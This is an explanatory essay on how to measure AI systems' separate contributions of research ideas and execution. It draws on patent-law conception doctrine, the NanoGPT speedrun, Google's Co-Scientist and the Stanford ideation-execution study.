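# Separating conception from execution when measuring AI contributions to research

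## What are conception and execution, and why measure them separately?

The two broad contributions to a piece of research are conception, which is having the idea, and execution, which is carrying it out. AI systems now write the code for many research projects, run the experiments in some, and in a few cases take a project from the first idea to the finished paper. A single score for the finished work cannot show how much of the thinking they supplied.

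In an invented machine learning project, a researcher has a program that has learned from example photographs to recognise diseases of tomato plants. It does well on the farms that supplied its training data and badly everywhere else, and she decides that this failure is worth a few weeks' work. After looking through the errors, she suspects that the program has learned to recognise the soil as much as the leaves, since most of the sick plants in the training data grew on two farms with reddish soil. If so, cutting the leaves out of the pictures and pasting them onto backgrounds from other farms before training should help. She designs a test that trains five models on the ordinary photographs and five on the altered ones, then compares them on four farms whose photographs were not used in training. She writes the code and runs the training. The models trained on altered photographs are more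 accurate on three farms and less accurate on the fourth. The fourth farm may have had a bad camera, or the idea may be partly wrong. She runs one more comparison, settles on an interpretation and writes the paper.

Conception is forming the key idea, meaning the hypothesis, method or argument that the result depends on. In this example, it was suspecting the soil and thinking of the remedy, which may have taken an afternoon. Execution is turning a given idea into a result through detailed design, code, experiments, analysis and writing. Here it took most of the remaining weeks.

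Research judgement is harder to classify as conception or execution. It covers choosing the problem, picking among ideas, deciding when to abandon one, and deciding what the evidence shows. The researcher used it when she chose the problem, before she had any idea, and again after the experiments, when she had to decide what the fourth farm showed. If a colleague had given her the soil idea to test, she would still have had to make that second decision. A supervisor who picks the soil idea from a student's list of ten has neither conceived nor executed anything, though the project may owe its success to that choice.

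Evaluators who divide the work in two therefore have to decide where judgement belongs, and they decide differently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates "implementation" (writing code, debugging, running experiments) from "research taste", which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. Much of experimental design would count as execution under the definitions above. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses "taste" more narrowly, for judging, before anyone knows the outcomes, which experiments are worth running. Two "taste" scores may thus measure different decisions.

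### Agents, benchmarks and AI-scientist systems

An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code runner or a web search. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) describes an agent as a model, which produces text, and an outer program, usually called a scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. In one run that the paper reproduces, the agent had to detect several kinds of abuse in online comments. It planned to improve a standard model with two known training techniques and wrote the code, which crashed after 31 seconds because of one unsupported setting. The agent removed the setting, ran the program again for two hours, scored 0.993 (where 1 is perfect) and then planned its next improvement.

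That task comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 tasks from the competition website Kaggle. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets evaluators compare systems. In MLE-bench, an agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal according to thresholds on each competition's leaderboard. The medal depends on the whole loop, including both the choice of training techniques and the repaired line of code.

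Much research has no such answer key, and there the usual test is blind peer review, in which experts score a paper without knowing who wrote it. Developers have used it to test AI-scientist systems, software that takes an agent through the research process from idea to written paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present one such system, The AI Scientist, which proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where the reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which. One paper received an average review score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

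### The two-by-two layout

The basic experimental layout crosses the source of the idea with the executor. Applied to the tomato project, it looks like this:

| | A person executes | An AI system executes |
|---|---|---|
| A person has the idea | The researcher suspects the soil and tests the idea herself | The researcher writes the idea down and an agent tests it |
| An AI system has the idea | A model proposes the idea and the researcher tests it | An agent proposes the idea and tests it |

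Comparing along a row tells about execution. The researcher and the agent start from the same written idea, so if the agent's studies come out worse over many such ideas, the trouble lies in how it carries them out. An evaluation that gives the agent the idea and measures only how well it does the rest is a supplied-idea test. (A question-only test, by contrast, gives the agent a research question and withholds the known or intended answer, so that the agent has to find an idea as well.)

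Comparing results down a column measures conception, because the executor stays the same while the source of the ideas changes. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did this with people as executors. They recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea in natural language processing, 19 from human experts and 24 from a language model. The researchers could name preferred topics, but the study assigned ideas at random because people free to choose would have taken the ideas that looked best. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects, and the reviewers of the finished projects did not know where the ideas had come from.

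The same comparison is much cheaper with an AI system as executor. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) passed ideas from several AI methods to one shared experiment agent, and found that replacing the agent's own ideas with ideas formed separately changed the outcome. Kanke used the same two executor models for all six models under study, so that a model's weak programming would not count against its proposals. In TasteVal, the executor is a fixed agent called the Coder. Either a person or a model acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments and interprets the results but never writes experiment code. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Because the research problem is given, this setup measures experimental design and interpretation separately from execution, but does not measure the choice of problem.

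A fair comparison also needs equal resources. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives the example of adding an independent critic to a research system. To attribute a gain to the critic, one has to compare versions with and without it that use the same model and a similar computing budget, including the computing the critic itself uses. An agent with ten times the researcher's computing time might win along a row without being any better at execution.

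Measuring only two cells is sometimes not enough, because the effect of changing the executor can depend on who had the idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers from people's ideas average 6 out of 10 when people execute them and 5 when agents do, while papers from AI ideas average 5 and 2. Handing execution to an agent then lowers the average by one point for people's ideas and by three for AI ideas. Perhaps the AI ideas were vague, and experienced researchers filled the holes while agents took the text literally. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that the question of how good agents are at execution has no single answer in this case. An executor can also suit some ideas better than others for reasons that have little to do with quality. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), either the model that proposed an idea or GPT-5 executed it. For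 most models, a high share of the ideas ran to completion, especially when the model executed its own.

A single score for a finished paper allows neither kind of comparison. The 6.33 for The AI Scientist's paper belongs in the bottom-right cell, but there are no scores in the neighboring cells to compare it with. Either a good idea with mediocre experiments or a plain idea carried out with care could have earned it. Its place in that cell is also only approximate, because people set the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

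A low score can also hide good execution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors rejected the agents' work. The rejections alone would suggest general incompetence, but the agents had completed all of the engineering without human help.

The same difficulty arises for single decisions inside a project. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outcome of one run depends on execution and circumstances as well as on judgement. Part of its solution was to find attempts at the same task that began the same way and then diverged. The paper also includes cases in which an agent abandoned one direction for another that worked. Models were asked to pick the better direction without seeing what followed. The best model got 59.7% right.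 Guessing would have got 25%, because an answer counted only if the model picked the correct direction again when the order of the two options was reversed.

### Why the separation matters

One reason to measure conception and execution separately is to assign credit fairly. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes a project in which an agent wrote scientific software under a physicist's supervision. The agent accounted for most of the working time, but the physicist made three decisive interventions: redesigning the software's architecture, rejecting a patch that adjusted the calibration, and identifying the correct formula. Dividing credit by hours or lines of code would give nearly all of it to the agent. The paper argues for weighing contributions by how hard they were to replace. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses a similar standard to argue that an AI system should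 get substantial credit where there is evidence that it supplied the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Applying either standard requires a record of who contributed what. A percentage would not be enough, because a conceptual correction and thousands of lines of generated code have no common measure, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) notes.

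Forecasts of how fast AI could automate research give another reason. The *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) separates coding from research taste because automated coding gets experiments built faster, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. The benefit of faster coding shrinks once an AI company runs short of computing power for its experiments. In the model's fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capability quicker than the one before.

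A measurement of taste can therefore change the forecast substantially. In TasteVal, the best model, Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts while using less computing time by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the forecasting model, the probability of the taste-driven runaway rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive, which is fair because it assumes that eight tasks with quick, checkable feedback can stand in for frontier research. After early results from the same evaluation, a forecaster at AI Futures, the group behind the forecasting model, made a smaller change, raising the figure for how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3.

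Some forecasters doubt that taste matters so much. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, uses 8 parameters to the AI Futures model's 33. It concludes that without superhuman taste, existing trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI, but later. The AI company Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that most AI progress comes incrementally, from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so abundant execution would speed up research a great deal even if people still set the direction. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) holds instead that the idea limits what execution can achieve. The dispute is about how soon a laboratory with abundant execution would run out of ideas worth executing, and an evaluation that measures conception and execution together cannot help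 resolve it.

Measuring the two separately also shows which parts of the work people must still check. People soon run out of time to review everything an agent produces, so they need to know where the errors are. According to Anthropic's mid-2026 account, its Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but people were still better at picking worthwhile problems, telling sound results from doubtful ones, and seeing when to give up on an approach. The experiment in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) includes human checks at similar points. In its constrained version, a person must approve the choice of question, the method for drawing conclusions from the data, and the decision to publish, while fixed code processes the data. For the tomato project, this would mean trusting a well-tested agent to paste the leaves and train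 the models, and having a person closely examine the fourth farm.

The main objection to measuring conception and execution separately is that ideas change during the work. Yu and colleagues observe that AI-scientist systems often interleave forming ideas with execution, as when an agent proposes its next change to a program that already runs. Si and colleagues kept the two apart by forbidding substantial changes to the assigned methods, but they still had to drop one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher carrying it out had to invent the details of the method.

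## When can someone be said to have had the key idea?

Under US law, the inventors are the people who conceived an invention, however much work others did to make it function. Patent lawyers have therefore long had to deal with ideas that were incomplete when the work began. They call the mental part of inventing "conception", and building the invention or showing that it works "reduction to practice".

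### The patent-law standard

In US patent law, the usual standard for conception comes from *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. An inventor must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The court read this as requiring a particular solution, not just a general goal or research plan. The idea is complete when a person with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. Because nobody else can observe conception, a mental act, courts also want evidence from the time, preferably a written description.

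The case concerned AZT, a drug against HIV. In October 1984 Janet Rideout, a scientist at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome, chose AZT and several other compounds for tests against two mouse retroviruses related to HIV. AZT did well, and by 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application for treating AIDS with it. That same week the company sent a sample, labelled only "Compound S", to Samuel Broder at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), who had a test that used live HIV and human cells. Later in February the NIH test showed that the compound worked against HIV. Years later, two makers of generic drugs argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors because, until their test, the company had only hoped that AZT would work.

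The court rejected this argument for five of the six patents. The draft already gave the compound, the disease, the doses and the ways of giving the drug, and a skilled person could have followed it. It was irrelevant whether the company's scientists had good reason to expect success, or how well results from mouse viruses predict results for HIV. The judges accepted that the NIH scientists had used considerable skill that very few other people had, but concluded that they had used it to confirm an idea that was already complete.

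The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. An NIH patient study first showed that rise. Nothing in the record showed that the company's scientists had expected it, and experience with an earlier drug suggested that stopping the virus might only halt the loss of cells. The court sent this patent back for more fact-finding. Judge Lourie dissented, arguing that the rise was an inevitable result of the treatment and that treating it as a separate invention was like calling aspirin's relief of pain a second invention. The same disagreement can arise in research. If an agent tests the leaf-pasting idea from the tomato project and notices that the altered photographs also help with badly lit leaves, the researcher conceived the remedy, but whether she conceived that additional benefit is debatable.

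Conception in patent law is stricter than the everyday notion of a key idea because it has to include every feature of the claimed invention. It therefore covers some detailed design that an evaluator would count as execution. Evaluators can still use the test of completeness outside the law by giving a written idea to a competent executor and seeing whether the executor has to invent anything. By that standard, the project that Si and colleagues dropped because it was too vague began without a fully conceived idea.

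### Ideas that form during the experiments

Sometimes nobody has a complete idea until an experiment succeeds. Patent lawyers call this simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. In a 1940 dispute, two parties each claimed to have invented the use of known compounds as insecticides. Neither knew which insects the compounds would kill or how to apply them until the tests, so the court found that neither had conceived the invention earlier. In later cases, scientists claimed to have conceived a piece of DNA before they knew its sequence, but judges held that they could not have conceived a chemical without knowing its structure.

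The Federal Circuit added in the AZT case that working in an unpredictable field does not by itself delay conception. The court looked instead at whether later experiments, especially failures, showed that the idea was still changing. Lourie disagreed with this too, arguing that a later failure cannot undo an idea someone really had and that a later success does not show when they had it.

Much of the research that agents do falls under this doctrine. In a Kaggle competition, for example, an agent's winning method may not exist until shortly before the winning run. An evaluator following the majority's reasoning would compare the final method with the plan from before the first experiment. If the tomato researcher writes down that the leaves should be pasted onto other backgrounds, and the agent does this while adjusting their size, her idea has survived. But if pasting fails, blurring the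 soil also fails, and the agent ends up succeeding by training on leaf outlines, then the remedy arose during the experiments, and whoever chose the successive steps has a share in it. The court allowed that an experimenter can be a joint inventor by helping to arrive at a definite idea.

Lourie's objection is persuasive in the second version of the story. The researcher suspected the soil at the start, and she was right, even though her remedy failed. Recording only how far the final method departed from the plan would leave out that contribution. A dated log of proposals would record it, and would also help whoever later writes the contributor statement, because a finished paper usually presents the last version of an idea as if it had been the first.

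### When an AI system supplies the idea

In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents that named DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the only inventor. He stated that he had contributed nothing to the conception and that any skilled person could have put the system's output into practice. If so, DABUS had produced what the law would call a complete idea. The patent office did not challenge his account during the litigation, and the Federal Circuit did not need to examine it in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The court held that the statute defines an inventor as an "individual", meaning a human being, and declined to consider the nature of invention more generally. The ruling is therefore not evidence that AI systems cannot form key ideas. The court also left open the status of inventions that people make with AI.

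The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed this question in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). The office acknowledged that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor. It required a person who had worked alone with AI to pass a test that courts had developed for joint inventors, by making a significant contribution to every claim in the patent. If no person had contributed significantly to a claim, the examiner was to reject it.

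In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew all of its earlier guidance on AI-assisted inventions and replaced it. *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the test for joint inventors only among people, because a machine cannot be a joint inventor. It classes AI systems as instruments comparable to laboratory equipment. They may "generate ideas", and the examiner asks only whether the person conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) see the revision as a change of emphasis towards granting more patents, since both versions rest on the same court decisions.

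The 2025 text is unclear on a point that matters a great deal for research. It repeats the old definition, in which the idea forms in the inventor's mind, but it also frames the test as whether the person "possessed knowledge" of every part of the invention. Someone might gain all of that knowledge just by reading a model's answer carefully. An evaluator is trying to find out where the idea came from, so possessing the knowledge cannot be enough. The restriction to human beings comes from the wording of a statute, and an evaluator has no reason to keep it.

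### Depth and provenance in the NanoGPT speedrun

Even a definite idea with a known author may be trivial or taken directly from someone else's paper. In an April 2026 note, METR rated a long series of contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun on both counts. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record is a new version of the training program that beats the previous best time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. The contributors published their code with descriptions, so most of the ideas can be traced.

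A METR researcher, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, labeled each record by depth (how non-obvious the idea was) and provenance (where the idea came from).

| Scale | Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Using a library or tuning a setting | Upgrading the PyTorch software |
| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Raising the batch size in three phases |
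| Depth | Deep | A new idea, or a non-obvious transfer from elsewhere | Bigram Hash Embedding, which adds information about pairs of neighbouring words or word parts |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the model during training |
| Provenance | Imported | A known technique, applied directly | The Flash Attention 3 library |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | A wiring pattern from image-processing networks |
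| Provenance | Invented | The core idea arose in the speedrun | Muon; Paired Head Attention |

Shallow and moderate changes together gave about 21x of the 31x speed-up. Speed-ups multiply, so all the deep and breakthrough ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5. Grouped by origin, imported ideas gave 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and invented ideas 1.6x, which multiply to roughly the total. One record cut the time substantially just by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. The tool is sophisticated, but the rating covers only what the contributor added, not the thinking the tool's designers had done elsewhere.

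Invention still matters. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, because contributors could still make large gains by importing published research. About a third of the 57 later records were inventions, and by then most of the easy gains were gone. An invention can also be worth more outside the contest than in it. Muon was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and the 1.6x doesn't include any of that benefit.

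Four of the later records credit an AI agent alongside a human. The agents were specialised systems from four companies or teams, and their contributions included a faster piece of low-level code and changes to the training schedule. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. Four records are too few to support a conclusion about what AI can conceive. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records drawn at random will include no invention about one time in five. METR also found the four hard to tell apart from recent human records.

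There are other reasons for caution. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how much computing the agents used, or how many attempts failed before one set a record. The top level of the scale depends on wide adoption, which takes time, so an idea from early 2026 could hardly have reached that level by April. One of the agents, Station, also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, which no human contributor had noticed, and this kind of finding doesn't fit well anywhere on the scale. Evaluators who run agents on the speedrun themselves, with hints or without the human records, can control most of these conditions.

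### Vague prompts and long lists

Suppose the tomato researcher types only that her program should work on new farms, and a model answers with the complete leaf-pasting procedure. She had a goal, and the model supplied the particular solution. Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, a person who only presented a problem to an AI system might not be an inventor of what came out, but the way someone constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution could count as a significant contribution. That principle is no longer in force, but it is still sensible for research. If she had written that the program seemed to have learned the soil, she would have contributed the hypothesis, and the model would have contributed only the remedy.

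When applying the executor test, the evaluator should ask what a competent person could have done with the researcher's words and no model. A strong model can turn almost any prompt into a working method, so if the model is the executor, almost any prompt will pass for a complete idea. The evaluator can also give the model a one-line prompt from someone who knows nothing about the project. If the model returns the same procedure, the researcher's wording added little.

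A person who picks one suggestion out of a thousand is a different case. Under the 2024 guidance, someone did not necessarily become an inventor by recognising the value of an AI system's output, particularly when any skilled person could see that value. Rideout also chose AZT from a long list, but it was a list of chemicals, and she and her colleagues still had to form the idea of using one of them against AIDS. A researcher choosing among a thousand finished proposals is in the same position as the supervisor with the student's list of ten.

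When a person picks one proposal from a list, the value of that choice depends on how many of the others would also have worked. If 999 of a thousand proposals would have failed, the person who found the good one was responsible for most of the project's success, but if half would have worked, a random pick would have done nearly as well. Testing a random sample of the rejected proposals would show which case applies, but evaluators rarely have the means to do it. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses, looked for new uses of existing drugs. The search covered 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 possible pairs. For one form of leukaemia, cancer specialists received 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five to test in the laboratory, where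 three inhibited the cancer cells. Measuring how much the specialists added would require testing some of the 25 candidates they passed over.

Another trial of the same system included a small comparison of this kind. According to New Scientist's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* (2025), Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested three drugs the system had selected to treat liver fibrosis and two he had selected himself. Two of the system's three showed promise in miniature livers grown from human cells, and neither of his did, although his choices had more published evidence behind them. Five drugs are far too few to rank the two selectors. An outside scientist also objected that all the drugs the system had found were already known to act against fibrosis, so the selection may have been good without the idea being new.

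### Rediscovery and unacknowledged borrowing

Language models are trained on much of the published literature, so an idea that looks original may be recalled from that training. METR distinguishes two forms of this problem in the speedrun. The training data may include the winning code, which an evaluator can address by starting the agent from the latest record. It may also include the paper that inspired the code, which is much harder to rule out.

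To measure how often AI-written proposals repeat existing work without saying so, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in natural language processing to examine 50 AI-written research documents. These were 36 new proposals on topics the experts knew well, four showcase proposals from an earlier study led by Si, and ten papers by the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Whenever a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the people who had written the earlier papers to ask whether they agreed.

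After this check, 24% of the documents had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The figure was 36% when cases in which the original authors could not be reached were included. Only two of the 50 documents got a 1. One showcase proposal offered a new way to measure a language model's uncertainty, based on a "resonance graph". The experts traced it to a 2023 paper that uses the same object under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in the earlier study had missed it, probably because they were asked to judge novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

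The result is also weaker because the experts were instructed to presume plagiarism, which may have led them to see too much of it. In four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The experts did not review any human-written proposals with the same instructions, so nobody knows how many of those would have scored 4 or 5. The new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the rate for current systems could be quite different.

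Automatic checks could not have replaced the experts. The program that generated the proposals included a filter that searched for similar papers, but it removed only about 1% of the proposals. Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 known papers. Models that were given a disguised version together with the original recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to find the original with a search tool, accuracy fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. From memory alone, accuracy was 1.3% for Claude and 33% for GPT-4o, so asking a model where its idea came from is a poor way to establish provenance. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised versions it received.

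Bigram Hash Embedding, which METR counts as a deep invention, combined a technique from 2017 with ideas from a system by the AI company DeepSeek. An AI-written proposal that did the same without naming its sources might well have scored a 4. Failing to credit sources is a fault in the writing, but it doesn't determine how much of the idea was new. A student who works out a published method without having seen it has conceived it, though too late for a patent. Evaluators can seldom tell whether a model that may have read the paper also worked out the method independently, so they should record separately whether the idea was new to the world and whether the model had access to a source.

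### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

One way around the problem is to pose a question whose answer is known but not yet public. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had such a question about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria inside protein shells. The DNA carries instructions for the shell, but to enter a new bacterium the shell needs a tail from a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Each phage's tail fits only a narrow range of bacteria, so the question was how the same cf-PICIs could appear in many species. After years of work, the team found that the shells can attach to the tails of different phages.

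Before publishing their finding, Penadés's team put the puzzle to Google's system. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs hijack the tails of diverse phages. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. The rank matters because a long unranked list might have contained the answer by luck.

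Accounts of what the system received differ in tone. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, it had "only minimal background information". Horizons' *Large language models*, an article in a Swiss research magazine, reports that the system received the research question, the team's introduction and the list of references, while the results stayed secret because of a pending patent. The New Scientist article adds that the material included the team's own 2023 paper, which already reported that these elements steal phage tails. The researchers believed at the time that the shells could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, and learned later that the shells also pick up loose tails outside cells. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told New Scientist.

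These accounts are compatible. Nobody has shown that the unpublished result leaked, so the system probably formed the hypothesis without it. But the material already contained the most important component, the stealing of tails, and the system had to extend it from one phage to many. On METR's provenance scale this is an adapted idea. An introduction written by people who already know the answer may also lead a reader towards it. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* makes clear that the team chose the problem, and deliberately picked one it had already worked through.

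It is harder to say how deep the remaining step was. The human experts had missed it for some time, which suggests that it was not obvious. New Scientist offers a less flattering explanation, that the system overlooked the supposed restriction to a single cell that had held the researchers back. The reasons behind an idea would not matter in patent law, but they matter for predicting whether a system will have good ideas again. Penadés also reported that other AI systems had failed to find the answer, but some failed even when given the paper describing it, so their failure is weak evidence of how difficult the step was. A better comparison would be to run the same system many times with and without the 2023 paper and record how often the right hypothesis came first.

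## Do AI-generated research ideas hold up when they are carried out?

Someone who reads a research proposal has to guess whether it will work. In an experiment at Stanford University, experts who read proposals rated AI ideas higher than human ones, but the lead disappeared once other researchers had carried the ideas out. Si and colleagues call this fall in ratings between the proposal and the finished project the ideation-execution gap. Studies with newer models mostly suggest the same pattern, but they either evaluate only the proposals or have an agent carry them out.

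### Rating the ideas as proposals

The experiment began with a comparison of proposals written by researchers and by AI. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one idea within ten days. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy, and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an idea on the same topic. All the ideas concerned prompting, or ways of instructing a language model, because such projects need little computing power.

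The program collected up to 120 papers on a topic, wrote 4,000 short ideas and removed near-duplicates, which left about 5%, or 200. It then ranked the remaining ideas in a tournament of paired comparisons. When Si and colleagues tested this ranker on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. Si also chose 49 of the program's ideas by hand, and only 17 of them were among the 49 the ranker had selected.

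To hide where each idea came from, the researchers and the program used the same template, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small test, experts could tell the AI ideas from the human ones no better than chance. Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. In total, 104 people took part as writers or reviewers.

The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly lower on feasibility, but the study was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since the researchers wrote them on request in ten days. The scores may also overstate the novelty of the AI ideas, because Gupta and Pruthi's experts later traced one of the program's showcase proposals to a 2023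 paper.

### The same ideas as finished projects

For the execution study, Si and colleagues took 19 human and 24 AI ideas from these proposals and randomly assigned one to each of 43 researchers. Each researcher had three months to run the proposed experiments and write a four-page paper. They worked an average of 113 hours on a human idea and 94 on an AI idea. Fifty-eight experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and their code.

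| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas: proposal → project | AI ideas: proposal → project | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Effectiveness scores show the gap most directly. Reviewers rated how well they expected a proposed method to work, and how well it had worked once the project was finished. Between the two stages, the AI ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas lost 0.05, a difference of 1.83. The AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas to 0.66 behind, so almost two thirds of that difference comes from the high scores the AI ideas received as proposals.

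The evidence that AI ideas were rated higher as proposals is stronger than the evidence that they were rated lower as finished projects. Their lead as proposals was significant on all four measures. The change in scores between the two stages also differed significantly between AI and human ideas on all four. The AI ideas' deficit as finished projects was not significant on any measure when each project counted once. For effectiveness, the corrected p-value was 0.27, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Si and colleagues counted every review separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on everything except novelty. The test by project is safer to rely on, because four reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about human ideas. The study shows that expert readers overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but it leaves open whether the AI ideas were actually worse.

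Neither group did well. Both averaged slightly below an overall score of 4, which meant rejection at a major conference. For effectiveness, reviewers gave a 3 to a method that was about as good as existing ones and a 5 to one with mixed results. The human ideas held up partly because readers had low expectations of them.

The ratings of the proposals also did little to predict which ideas would succeed. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32.

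### Why the AI ideas fell further

The executors do not seem to have spoiled the AI ideas. They made an average of 2.9 changes to each human project and 3.1 to each AI project, and left the core methods alone. Typically they switched to more suitable data, used newer models or filled in the exact wording of a prompt. One AI proposal had named a dataset that did not exist. Reviewers gave both groups nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea and the same score for code quality.

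To save time and money, the executors replaced human judges with automatic scoring in six projects, all based on AI ideas. The proposals had included plans to recruit people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge a model's answers. In one project, the planned human study had been a major reason for the reviewers' excitement, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was missing. But when Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the difference in effectiveness rose slightly, to 1.87.

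The information reviewers had seems to be a larger part of the explanation. Reviewers of proposals often wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, while reviewers of finished papers could see, for example, that an elaborate method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had hardly mentioned.

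This doesn't explain why the human ideas kept most of their scores, since their reviewers gained the same kind of information. Perhaps researchers who have run many such experiments know which methods tend to disappoint. Selection may also have contributed. The AI ideas, unlike the human ones, were chosen from about 200 candidates per topic, using a ranker that predicted which papers a conference would accept. This kind of selection will pick some ideas that only look good to reviewers, and their scores will fall when someone tests them.

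### First versions of ideas

The experiment covered one narrow field and used a model from mid-2024. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons, and their absence may have unbalanced the groups in ways nobody can check. A more basic limitation is that participants were not allowed to change the assigned methods, whereas researchers normally revise an idea when it isn't working.

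*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reconstructs how the ideas behind eight real projects developed. In one project, the researchers wanted a program to turn tables into sentences after training on only a few hundred examples. They began with an existing program that could either copy words from the table or generate its own. In their first results, the program learned to copy from a few examples but not to write fluently. They kept the copying half and replaced the other half with a model that had already learned to write. In all eight projects, the decisive change concerned one part of the idea and followed from a specific result or paper.

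Under the Stanford rules, a researcher who got that first result would have had to report a failure. The study therefore compared first versions of ideas, so an AI idea that needed one repair could have received the same low score as a hopeless one.

Li and Chen also tested how much a judge can learn from the text of an idea alone. They made 26 pairs, each with the version of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to other literature did not prevent this.

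### Evidence from newer models

A proper replication would have people carry out human ideas and ideas from a stronger model under the same rules. The 2026 studies described here use newer models but change the design, so they test only parts of the Stanford result.

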